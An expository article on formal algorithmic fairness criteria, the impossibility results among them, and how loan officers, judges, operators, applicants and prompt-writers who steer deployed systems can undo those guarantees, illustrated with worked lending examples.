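# Do Formal Fairness Criteria Secure Human Values When People Steer Deployed Systems?

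## Formal fairness criteria and the people who steer a system

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether banks, courts and employers treat people fairly when they use statistical models to make decisions about them. The practice is much older than the field. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, dates predictions of reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scores to the middle of the 20th century.

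The present debate became prominent in 2016, when the news website ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, but they measured different things. Computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect tool can't generally equalize both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

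Each side relied on a formal fairness criterion, a mathematical condition on a system's outputs meant to express fairness between groups or individuals. But there are usually people between a system's output and the decision that reaches a defendant or loan applicant.

### What the criteria require

*Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) uses the term formal modelling for any work that puts a problem into mathematical or algorithmic form to study it, forecast an outcome or choose what to do. A lender's model might represent each applicant as a list of recorded facts, and both the outcome (whether the applicant repays) and the decision (whether to lend) as a yes or no. A formal model of a value is a function of those same objects. To model fairness, a designer typically picks a rate computed from groups, outcomes and decisions, and requires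 it to be equal across groups. The model leaves out how the lender explained a refusal and whether the applicant could appeal, unless somebody adds them.

Let G be an applicant's group, let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and let D = 1 if the system approves the loan. Then P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the probability that the system approves an applicant from group A who would repay.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

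P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

This condition does not depend on whether applicants repay, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. A bank could choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still comply as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, the condition rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who would repay.

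Their own proposal compares applicants who would behave alike. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who merit the favourable decision, each group receive it at the same rate (the true positive rate):

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people who would default, so that false positive rates are equal too:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

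A perfect predictor always passes both tests.

Predictive parity starts from the other end. It takes the people whom the system approves and asks what share of them repay, a quantity that statisticians call the positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The attraction here is that an approval carries the same information whoever holds it.

A "positive" is a good result for the person in lending but a bad one in criminal justice, where it means a high-risk label. A false positive in lending is someone who got a loan and defaulted, while in a bail hearing it is someone labeled high-risk who would not have reoffended.

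### A lending example

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. In both groups, a rule approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approvals among them (80%) | 48 | 32 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approvals among them (20%) | 8 | 12 |
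| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 48 of 56 (86%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The rule satisfies equalized odds by construction, and therefore equal opportunity, because it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It fails demographic parity because it approves 56% of A and 44% of B. It also fails predictive parity because approved applicants in A are more likely to repay than those in B. Both gaps come from the base rates, meaning the share of each group that would repay, which is 60% in A and 40% in B. For every 100 applicants, the rule therefore approves 48 good loans and 8 bad ones in A, compared with 32 good loans and 12 bad ones in B.

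To restore predictive parity while still approving 80% of repayers in B, the bank could make only about five bad loans there alongside the 32 good ones, instead of 12. This would match the 86% repayment rate among approved loans in A, but the bank would then approve 9% of B's defaulters and 20% of A's, which violates equalized odds. Adding demographic parity to equalized odds is even worse. Let t be the common approval rate for repayers and f the common rate for defaulters. Equal approval rates require 0.6t + 0.4f = 0.4t + 0.6f, which is true only if t = f. The bank would have to approve defaulters as readily as repayers, so its decisions would be no better than a lottery at selecting people who repay.

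Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates into one equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate (the share of true positives that the rule misses):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives an FPR of 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 2/3 × 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.2. The first factor depends only on the group's base rate, so if base rates differ between groups while PPV and FNR are the same, FPR has to differ. In the data on 6,150 COMPAS defendants that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at high-risk cutoffs of four and above, so its error rates had to differ between the two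 groups at those cutoffs.

The equation also shows two cases in which the criteria don't conflict. The first is when base rates are equal, because equal error rates then guarantee predictive parity. If 60 applicants in B had been ready to repay, all four criteria would have held at once. The second is when a rule produces no false positives. A bank that approved half the repayers in each group and no defaulters would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it rejected the other half of the repayers.

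That last exception no longer applies under the stricter conditions that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They studied probability scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, and set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group turn out positive. People who turn out positive must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who turn out negative. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

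The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If repayers average y and defaulters average x, then py + (1 − p)x = p. The other two conditions force x and y to be the same in both groups, which in the lending example gives

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6
0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

and the only solution is y = 1, x = 0. Every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates the two equations collapse into one and there is room for imperfect scores. One that always works is to give everybody the same score, though this is hardly informative.

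Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only where prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, whether by software or by a committee of human experts.

### What a fairness guarantee covers

All four criteria are statements about the joint distribution of group, outcome and output. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they don't depend on what the input features mean or how the predictor works. A guarantee that a system meets one of these criteria therefore covers the algorithm's outputs on a given population, if people carry out those outputs as issued.

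The applicant population can change. Suppose the bank opens a branch where only 20 of 100 applicants from group B would repay, and the rule's error rates stay the same. The rule approves 16 repayers and 16 defaulters. Equalized odds still holds, but the share of approved group B applicants who repay falls from 73% to 50%. If the bank had certified the rule for predictive parity, it would need to do so again.

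The guarantee is also hard to check. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and a court learns who reoffends only among the people it releases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) discuss this as the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in the courts. The lending example stipulates that 80% of the people who would repay get approval, but in practice somebody has to estimate whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

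The condition that people carry out the outputs fails most obviously. The CCC workshop report points out that a property of the output need not be a property of the decisions unless the decision maker strictly follows the recommendation. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, call an algorithm fair in isolation when its outputs meet a criterion, whatever people then do with them. They argue that most of the literature has studied this kind of fairness.

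The gap can also benefit people. The CCC report cites a case where algorithmic CV screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates. It also notes that a tool whose output violates a fairness criterion may still leave decisions no worse than they were without the tool.

### Four kinds of steering

Steering is any human action that changes a deployed system's behavior or the effects of that behavior. Four groups of people can steer a system, and they disrupt different parts of its fairness guarantee.

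Those who make the final decision can override the algorithm's output. Ge and colleagues model this with a compliance function, which records for each type of person whether the human decision-maker adopts the algorithm's decision or applies their own policy. If compliance differs by group, the final decisions can violate a fairness criterion that the algorithm satisfies. For example, a loan officer might accept every recommendation for group A but turn down a quarter of the approvals in group B, without regard to who would repay. The share of B's repayers who get a loan then falls from 80% to 60% (24 of 40), while A's stays at 80%. The decisions no longer satisfy equal opportunity, though the algorithm hasn't changed. Ge and colleagues therefore propose compliance-robust fairness, a guarantee that no pattern of following or ignoring the algorithm leaves decisions less fair than people's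 unaided ones. They don't treat overriding as inherently bad, though. An officer may have relevant information that isn't in the database, which is a large part of the case for having an officer.

How people respond to a system that judges them matters a lot. Some change how they appear to the system without changing whether they would repay. The rule in the example refuses 32 of A's 40 defaulters. If ten of those 32 get approved by learning which recorded facts count and arranging to have them, A's false positive rate rises from 20% to 45% while B's stays at 20%. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) derives conditions under which such responses make a fairness-constrained classifier less fair than an ordinary one, by the same measure the constraint uses.

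Others change their actual behaviour. If the prospect of a loan led 20 more applicants in B to put their finances in order, the base rates would be equal and the incompatibility would disappear. Penn and Patty (2026) observe in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that the classic results hold behaviour fixed, and that when behaviour can change, equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together, though sometimes only if the same decision carries different rewards or penalties for different groups.

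Operators set thresholds and priorities. A score becomes a decision only when someone chooses a cutoff, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that choice normative because it trades one kind of error for another. The choice can also violate a fairness criterion. Hardt and colleagues show that if a score satisfies equalized odds, any cutoff shared by all groups preserves it. Otherwise, their method achieves equalized odds by setting a separate cutoff for each group, sometimes with randomization. A manager who later tightens those cutoffs to reduce bad loans has no guarantee that error rates will still match across groups.

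British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. According to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher confidence threshold, which significantly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the higher threshold was withdrawn the following month.

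The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results emphasises that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match. It also announces a replacement algorithm "which can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". That wording is accurate, but the equality depends on the setting, and operators had already moved the old system off a setting that reduced the bias. Human review guards against wrong matches, but its effect on the disparity depends on how evenly reviewers catch errors across demographic groups.

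Users who write instructions are the newest group of people who steer these systems. A general-purpose language model has no built-in rule for granting loans, so how it ranks applicants depends partly on how the user words the request. A user who asks for a ranking by "reliability" might get a different order than one who asks about "stability", even with the same applicants. An audit under one set of instructions is evidence about those instructions, and auditors need to test how far its findings apply to others.

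### Two questions

Whether a formal fairness criterion still holds when people steer a system is a separate question from whether the criterion expresses the human value it is meant to secure. The two are easy to confuse because a system may produce unfair decisions if the answer to either is no.

Fish and Stark start from a similar pair of conditions before proposing their own criteria for designers. They say that a formal model of a value should bear a reasonable relation to that value, and that people should use the model for a purpose that supports the value. They observe that "fair" models often fail even their own limited criteria in everyday use. One can settle whether a model still meets its criteria in use, at least in principle, by proving a theorem or by counting the decisions that people actually made.

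Counting outcomes can't settle whether a formal criterion expresses what people mean by fairness. A bank that allocates loans by lottery satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, and its staff could carry out the draw faithfully for years. An applicant with a spotless record who loses may still say that the bank has treated her unfairly, and the bank can't answer her complaint by citing its approval rates. Conversely, a loan officer who learns that a hospital bill explains some group B applicants' missed payments, and approves loans they would otherwise have been denied, may violate equalized odds, yet many people would think the lending had become fairer.

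Because of the incompatibility results, a designer usually has to choose among criteria that all sounded reasonable, which makes the question of expression hard to avoid. The results don't determine which one to choose, and philosophers disagree about whether any of them captures fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a risk tool that wrongly labels more Black than white prisoners as high risk. This looks unfair to the Black prisoners if the label leads to longer detention, but not if it leads to helpful services, even though every error rate is the same. Chouldechova, whose equation is often quoted in these arguments, says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

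Expression can also fail at the outcome variable, Y. Y is supposed to represent what matters, such as whether someone commits another crime, but courts can't observe that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that validation studies often use rearrest or a new conviction instead, which makes Y a measurable proxy. Many crimes go unreported, and the number police record varies with their resources. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, a tool can have equal error rates for rearrest but unequal ones for crime.

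## Theorems on fairness once people respond to the output

### An unprejudiced officer with a fair classifier

*Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) studies a loan officer who can overrule a classifier, has no prejudice against either group, and only wants to make good loans. It proves that, outside some special cases, she has a reason to treat the two groups differently even when the classifier's error rates are equal across them. The CCC report calls this statistical discrimination, meaning that the officer uses group membership because it helps her predict repayment.

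The lending rule from the previous section shows how this happens. It satisfies equalized odds, but approved applicants have an 86% chance of repaying in A and only a 73% chance in B. Suppose a loan makes money only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, and the officer sees both the recommendation and the applicant's group. She will lend to approved applicants from A and refuse those from B. As a result, 80% of the applicants in A who would repay still get loans, but none of those in B do.

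Whether equalized odds survives depends on the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. The applicants whom the rule rejects would repay 27% of the time in A and 14% in B. If her break-even rate were anywhere between 27% and 73%, she would follow the rule for everybody and equalized odds would survive. It would fail if her break-even rate fell between the two groups' repayment rates for the same recommendation. Lenders with thin margins need high repayment rates, so a break-even rate between 73% and 86% is plausible.

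Morgan and Pass require both fair treatment and rational fairness. Fair treatment, an approximate form of equalized odds, requires that among people with the same true outcome, the probability of any given output differ between groups by a factor of at most e^ε. They use a ratio because a difference can hide discrimination. If a classifier picks out a random 1% of one group and nobody from the other, the difference is only 0.01, but the ratio is infinite. Rational fairness requires that, whatever the decision-maker's options and payoffs, she have a strategy that ignores group membership and comes within a small factor of the best payoff available to her. The payoffs may depend only on her decision and the person's true outcome, so they cannot include a preference for one group.

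For yes-or-no outcomes, the theorem allows a classifier to satisfy fair treatment at level ε and rational fairness at level ε/5 only if the groups' base rates are within a factor of e^(4ε) of each other or the recorded facts perfectly separate repayers from defaulters. When ε is 0.1, the first condition requires base rates within a factor of about 1.49, but the example's 60% and 40% differ by a factor of 1.5. So for these applicants, every imperfect classifier either gives some output to people in one group over 10% more often than to comparable people in the other, or leaves the decision-maker more than 2% worse off in some decision if they ignore the group.

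The proof uses Chouldechova's equation written in terms of odds. If error rates are equal, the groups' odds of repayment after approval differ by the same factor as their odds before it, and some decision-maker will have a break-even point between the two groups' odds after approval. The 4ε comes from applying an approximate equality four times, which contributes a factor of e^ε each time.

Morgan and Pass credit an anonymous reviewer with noticing that the exact version of the theorem, with ε at zero, follows from Chouldechova's work and a 1951 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. They add the approximate version, which matters because no real classifier has exactly equal error rates. They also extend the theorem to outcomes with more than two classes.

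A bank can order its officers to ignore the applicant's group, and the model shows how much payoff they lose by obeying. Suppose refusing a loan pays 0.8 for certain, while lending pays 1 if the applicant repays and nothing otherwise. An officer who always lends to approved applicants does badly on those from B, and one who never lends gives up profit on those from A. An officer's best group-blind policy is to lend to approved applicants at random, about 42% of the time. In each group, the best available payoff is then 4% higher than hers. Morgan and Pass find it intriguing that randomizing helps here, since a lone decision-maker normally gains nothing by it. A bank seems unlikely to adopt this policy, and an applicant seems even less likely to think it fair.

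The theorem shows that no classifier can remove the incentive to discriminate from every possible decision. It doesn't imply that every officer will discriminate. A designer who knows the officers' break-even point might still find a classifier that removes the incentive for that one decision, but it would work only until a change in interest rates moved the break-even point.

### Biased beliefs and group-blind predictions

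Morgan and Pass's officer knows the true repayment rates. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, instead consider a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups. They ask whether a prediction shown to this person should take group membership into account.

The decision-maker tries to estimate a number for each person, such as a test score, as accurately as possible. She starts with a belief about each group's average. The machine then shows her an average from past cases, which is either blind (calculated over both groups together) or aware (calculated over the person's own group only). She updates her belief by Bayes' rule and makes her estimate. The measure of unfairness is the gap between her estimates for two people who differ only in group.

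Let δ be the gap she believes in, Δ the true gap and w the weight she puts on the data. In the simplest version of the model, the average gap in her estimates is

- with the blind prediction: δ
- with the aware prediction: (1 − w)δ + wΔ

The weight is w = (n/2)τ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²), where n is the number of past cases, split equally between the groups, σ² is the variance among individuals, and τ² measures how unsure she is of each group's average. w moves towards 1 as she gets more data or has less confidence in her own belief.

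Suppose both groups average 60 points, but she believes that one averages 75 and the other 65. The true gap is 0 and the believed gap is 10. Let w be 0.8, and let the past cases average exactly 60 in each group. The blind prediction gives her an overall average of 60, where she expected 70. She lowers her overall estimate to 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62. Because she can't tell which group she was wrong about, she lowers both group estimates by the same 8 points, to 67 and 57, and the gap stays at 10. The aware prediction gives her an average of 60 for each group. Her estimates become 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 60 = 63 and 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 60 = 61, and the gap falls to 2.

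The aware estimates are also closer to the truth, with errors of 3 points and 1 point instead of 7 and 3. If a bank or school applied the predictions directly, the blind prediction would always treat the groups alike, while the aware one would reproduce any gap in the data, usually with a gain in accuracy if the gap is real. This familiar trade-off can disappear when a biased person makes the decision with the prediction's help, because the aware prediction can then lead to both a smaller gap and more accurate estimates. With a true gap of 4 points in the same example, direct use gives gaps of 0 for the blind prediction and 4 for the aware one, but the assisted person's gaps are 10 and 5.2.

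Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't need bell-shaped beliefs. If the decision-maker overestimates the gap and there is enough data, the aware prediction leaves a smaller gap with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The exception is when beliefs are so dogmatic that no amount of data can shift them. In the simple model, if the decision-maker overestimates the gap only slightly, the blind prediction leaves a larger gap but gives more accurate estimates, because splitting a small sample by group adds noise.

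The model's decision-maker has mistaken beliefs but wants to be right, so better information helps her. The model leaves out prejudice in the ordinary sense, where a person prefers one group and better information would not help in this way. It also treats the past cases as unbiased. If police records exaggerate one group's offending, the group-aware prediction repeats the exaggeration, and Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out group membership may then give more accurate results.

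They tested the idea in an online experiment in which 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses. Each participant saw up to twelve profiles of people who had taken a six-question maths test in an earlier study, and guessed how well each had done, with a reward for accuracy. The profile gave the test-taker's gender, age and education. Next to it was an average score for earlier test-takers, which served as the algorithm's prediction. The average covered everybody, people in the same age range, or people with the same age range and education. Each of these three averages was shown either for both genders together or only for the test-taker's gender, which made six conditions.

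Women had done better than men in the underlying data. Participants who saw averages that ignored gender still rated women lower than men overall, once the researchers weighted the profiles to match the population of test-takers. When participants saw gender-specific averages, the difference between their ratings of men and women was indistinguishable from zero. The averages themselves had the opposite pattern, equal for men and women when they ignored gender and higher for women when they were gender-specific.

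This looks like the model's prediction, but the details fit less well. Fewer of the women had a four-year degree, so the researchers also compared profiles of men and women with similar ages and education. Here participants given the gender-blind averages rated men and women about equally, while those given the gender-specific averages rated women higher, which was closer to the truth. But the model measures inequality by the gap between people who differ only in group, and by that measure including gender made the estimates less equal. Gillis and colleagues conclude that participants misunderstood how education relates to maths scores for women and for men, and weren't openly biased against women. They label the results preliminary. The experiment therefore supports the general point that a blind input can produce unequal human judgements, but only weakly supports the mechanism in the theorem.

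### Guarantees against selective compliance

Both of these models assume that the designer knows how the decision-maker thinks, but Ge and colleagues do not. A bank can study how its officers made decisions before it had an algorithm, but it can't observe which recommendations they will follow until the algorithm is in use, and by then the harm may have happened. Compliance-robust fairness therefore has to cover every pattern of compliance.

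In their model, x is an applicant's type (such as employment and past defaults) and a is the group. The officers' unaided policy π_H(x, a) is the probability that they approve such an applicant, and π_A(x, a) is the algorithm's. The compliance function c(x, a) is 1 where officers follow the algorithm and 0 where they don't. The combined policy is then

π_C(x, a) = π_A(x, a) if c(x, a) = 1, and π_H(x, a) otherwise.

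Unfairness here is the gap between the groups' approval rates among people who would repay, and the function c must not make this gap wider than it was when the officers decided alone. The requirement can't be stricter, because officers who ignore every recommendation will always reproduce their old gap.

Suppose officers on their own approve 60% of the good payers in A and 50% in B. The table compares two algorithms, each fair in isolation, under four patterns of compliance.

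| Officers follow the algorithm for | Algorithm approves 80% in both groups | Algorithm approves 55% in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A 60%, B 50%: gap 10 | A 60%, B 50%: gap 10 |
| Group A only | A 80%, B 50%: gap 30 | A 55%, B 50%: gap 5 |
| Group B only | A 60%, B 80%: gap 20 | A 60%, B 55%: gap 5 |
| Everybody | A 80%, B 80%: gap 0 | A 55%, B 55%: gap 0 |

Although the 80% algorithm can triple the gap, the 55% algorithm cannot widen it. Its rate lies between the officers' two rates, so any mixture of its policy and the officers' stays in that range.

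The theorem of Ge and colleagues makes this exact. If A is the group that officers favour, an algorithm is compliance-robustly fair if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its own gap is no larger than the officers' gap.
2. For every type of applicant in B, it approves at least as often as the officers do.
3. For every type of applicant in A, it approves at most as often as the officers do.

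The last two conditions mean that following the algorithm can only raise B's rate and lower A's, so A's lead can't grow. The condition on the algorithm's own gap keeps it from overshooting and putting A far behind B, which the other two would allow. All three conditions are also necessary. For example, if the algorithm were harsher than the officers on even one type of applicant in B, officers who followed it for that type and ignored it for everyone else would widen the gap.

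The conditions have to hold for each type, not just on average. Suppose half of B's good payers are salaried and half are self-employed, and officers approve 70% of the salaried and 30% of the self-employed, which averages 50%. An algorithm that approves 60% of everybody in both groups has no gap between them, and its rate for B is above the officers' average. But if officers follow it only for B's salaried applicants, B's rate falls to 45% while A's stays at 60%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15.

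As a corollary, if officers are already perfectly fair, the only compliance-robust algorithm is an exact copy of their own policy, which cannot improve their decisions. Any change to that policy could affect one group more than the other if officers adopted it selectively. The guarantee is therefore most useful where human decisions are most unequal.

Ge and colleagues show that the theorem also covers officers who comply at random, who comply only when the recommendation is close to their own view, or who average it with their own judgement. The result is more vulnerable to errors in the estimate of what officers would do unaided. If that estimate can be off by 2 percentage points for each type, the gap can still grow by up to 8 points, nearly as large as the original gap in the example.

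The third condition can also make lending decisions less accurate, because it forbids the algorithm from recommending more approvals for any type of applicant in A, even where officers are wrongly refusing people who would repay. In the table, the 80% algorithm never lowers a good payer's chance of a loan in either group, whatever the officers do, while the 55% algorithm takes loans away from good payers in A whenever officers follow it for that group. Someone who cares about both the gap and how many deserving people get loans could reasonably prefer the 80% algorithm, even though it fails the test.

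Still, an accurate compliance-robust algorithm often exists. Ge and colleagues prove that such an algorithm can improve on unfair officers whenever they are too strict on some type in the disadvantaged group or too lenient on some type in the advantaged group. The conflict arises when the algorithm must also be fair in isolation. In their example, adapted here to lending, 90% of one group and 10% of the other would repay, and officers assign approval probabilities of 90% and 5%. Nothing else is known about any applicant, so an algorithm that satisfies equal opportunity must give everyone the same probability, and the most accurate choice is 50%. Its average squared error is 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for the officers. An algorithm that assigns 90% and 10% is compliance-robust and slightly more accurate than the officers, but it is far from fair in isolation.

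That algorithm narrows the gap from 85 points to 80, which counts as an improvement under the definition, though few people in the second group would be satisfied with it. Compliance-robustness guarantees only that an algorithm won't make decisions less fair, so its value depends on how unfair they were before. The example is also extreme. An algorithm can have all three properties when the most accurate policy already satisfies equal opportunity and the officers have room to improve in the ways just described. Ge and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and suggest that designers who want fairer and more accurate decisions may have to give up fairness in isolation.

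They tried the approach on criminal sentencing records from Virginia, which in 2002 introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges might divert from prison. They used 15,106 sentences from before the tool's launch to estimate how each judge would decide unaided, and 7,327 sentences from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when each judge complied with the tool. They then simulated what would have happened if 170 judges had received advice from other algorithms, with race as the protected attribute and reoffending within three years as the outcome.

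With the most accurate algorithm, 54% of judges became less fair than they were unaided. The best algorithm with equal opportunity built in improved both accuracy and fairness on average, but 14% of judges became less fair and 27% became less accurate. With the compliance-robust algorithm, only two of the 170 judges became less fair, and by a negligible amount. Much as in the middle rows of the table, the judges whose fairness fell most were more likely to follow lenient advice when the defendant was white, except under the compliance-robust algorithm.

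The theorem guarantees the result for the compliance-robust algorithm, up to estimation error, so that result is less surprising than it looks. The 14% is more informative because it estimates how often an ordinary fairness constraint would have backfired. This estimate assumes, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, that judges would have complied with a different algorithm in the same pattern as with the real one.

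Their compliance-robust algorithm also needs the defendant's race as an input, because it sets a floor for defendants of one race and a ceiling for the other. Gillis and colleagues note that using race may be prohibited in many applications. Because the researchers built the algorithm separately for each judge, two defendants of the same race with identical records could get different risk scores in different courtrooms.

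The usual argument for keeping people involved is complementarity, where a person with an algorithm makes fewer errors than either would alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) show in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that this gain in accuracy can also conflict with fairness, because when complementarity is achieved, at least one group does worse than it did with the unaided person.

This follows from their assumption that, for each kind of case, the combined error rate lies between the person's and the algorithm's. The two together can beat the algorithm overall only if the person is better than it at some kinds of case. If she gives the algorithm any weight in those cases, she does worse there than she would have alone. Suppose an officer errs on 10% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, and an algorithm errs on 20% and 15%. If she relies mostly on herself for A and mostly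 on the algorithm for B, her error rates might be 12% and 18%. With groups of equal size she averages 15%, which beats both her own 20% and the algorithm's 17.5%, but applicants in A face more errors than if she had decided alone. She could avoid this by ignoring the algorithm exactly where she is better, but Donahue and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

In this example, the difference in error rates between the groups fell from 20 points to 6. Whether A's applicants have a complaint depends on whether fairness means being treated equally or not being made worse off by a change. Compliance-robustness doesn't settle this because it measures only the difference in error rates.

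### When the people judged respond

The CCC report warns that we can't judge a policy with everything else held constant, because people may change their behaviour in response to any metric. *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, by Estornell and colleagues, shows that when applicants do this, a classifier designed to be fair can become less fair than an ordinary one, even if both groups are equally good at gaming the system.

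Take 100 applicants in each group, with the following credit scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 30 | 25 |
| 50 to 59 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 to 49 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 40 | 30 | 45 |

An ordinary classifier with a cutoff of 50 approves 60% of group A and 35% of group B, a gap of 25 points. A designer who wants demographic parity notices that many of A's applicants are just above the cutoff and raises it to 60 for both groups. The approval rates fall to 30% and 25%, and the gap narrows to 5 points.

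If every applicant learns how to add up to 10 points to their score without becoming more likely to repay, the ordinary cutoff gives a loan to everyone whose original score is 40 or more, which is 70% of A and 55% of B. The fair cutoff gives one to everyone whose original score is 50 or more, which is 60% of A and 35% of B. The gap between the groups is back to 25 points under the fair cutoff and has shrunk to 15 under the ordinary one.

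The designer achieved parity by rejecting a band of applicants who came mostly from A, and those applicants needed only a little gaming to get back in. Estornell and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur when a classifier achieves fairness by being more selective than an ordinary one. They link it to data in which the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary cutoff, and find it common in experiments on several datasets. A designer who narrowed the gap by approving more applicants from B would run less of this risk.

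Lending rules can also change the people they apply to, even when applicants don't act strategically. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean, Rolf and colleagues, 2018) models how a group's credit scores change after a bank makes loans. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default, so approval benefits an applicant only if she is likely enough to repay.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. The lending rule approves 32 repayers and 12 defaulters among B's 100 applicants. Together they gain 1,600 points and lose 1,200, so the group's average score rises by 4 points. If the bank then has to match A's approval rate of 56%, and does so by lending more in B, it must approve 12 applicants it had rejected. At the repayment rate in that pool, about two of them will repay and ten will default. B's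 borrowers now gain 1,700 points and lose 2,200, so the group's average score falls by 5 points instead of rising by 4. The requirement was meant to help B, but it lowers the group's credit scores and therefore its members' chances of getting a loan next time.

Lending more to a group helps it up to a point, then harms it. Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to a helpful or a harmful amount of lending, depending on how the scores are distributed. A bank that seeks only profit avoids the harm of lending too much if its losses from defaults make it at least as cautious as the borrowers should be, although it may lend less than would be best for them. But if the bank systematically underestimates one group's creditworthiness, perhaps because it has poor data on that group, fairness criteria help under a wider range of conditions.

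The model covers a single round of lending, and its borrowers don't change their plans. The CCC report points to economics research on a slower response, in which whether a community expects fair treatment affects how much its members invest in their skills. Over a generation, that effect could help or harm the community more than the loss of a few points on a credit score.

### The contrast with differential privacy

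Some mathematical guarantees hold whatever people do with the output. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in a database. It requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance with someone's real record in the database would have a chance of between about 9% and 11% with a different one. Anybody can analyse the output, publish it or combine it with newspaper reports, and the guarantee still holds, because nothing they do to the output can extract information about the record that it doesn't contain.

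Morgan and Pass borrowed this distance measure for their definition of fair treatment, which has part of the same resilience. If a classifier satisfies fair treatment, so does any decision that depends only on its output, even a random one. Examples include applying a shared cutoff and tossing a coin for some of the applicants.

But loan officers know things besides the classifier's output. A stranger analysing a differentially private statistic doesn't have the database. If she did, she could read the records and the guarantee would be worthless. A loan officer is routinely like someone who has the database, because the applicant is in front of her and she can see the applicant's group for herself, even though the classifier limits what its output reveals about it.

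She can violate equal opportunity even without knowing applicants' groups, by applying the same rule to everyone. Suppose she turns down every approved applicant who has moved house in the past two years, and that a quarter of B's repayers and a tenth of A's have done so. If the classifier approves repayers who moved at the same rate as those who didn't, the share of repayers who get loans falls to 72% in A and 60% in B.

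Other fairness criteria can fail even when people use only the output. Morgan and Pass point this out for the condition that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group. If every repayer in group A scores 0.5, while half of the repayers in group B score 0.1 and the other half score 0.9, the averages match. But a cutoff of 0.6 approves none of A's repayers and half of B's.

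Calibration has a similar weakness, because a score can predict the same repayment rate in both groups while approval based on that score does not. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repayment in both groups and a score of 0.6 means 60%. A has 50 applicants at 0.9 and 10 at 0.6, while B has 10 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6. If a bank approves all of them, 85% of its borrowers from A will repay, compared with 65% of those from B.

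### What the theorems assume about behaviour

These results require different amounts of knowledge about people. Compliance-robustness holds for every pattern of following and ignoring advice, provided that the estimates of judges' unaided decisions are right and stay right. If judges come to rely on the algorithm and their own judgement drifts, those estimates go out of date. Morgan and Pass's theorem needs less data, but it describes an incentive. People don't always act on incentives, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many of a court's judges will act on this one.

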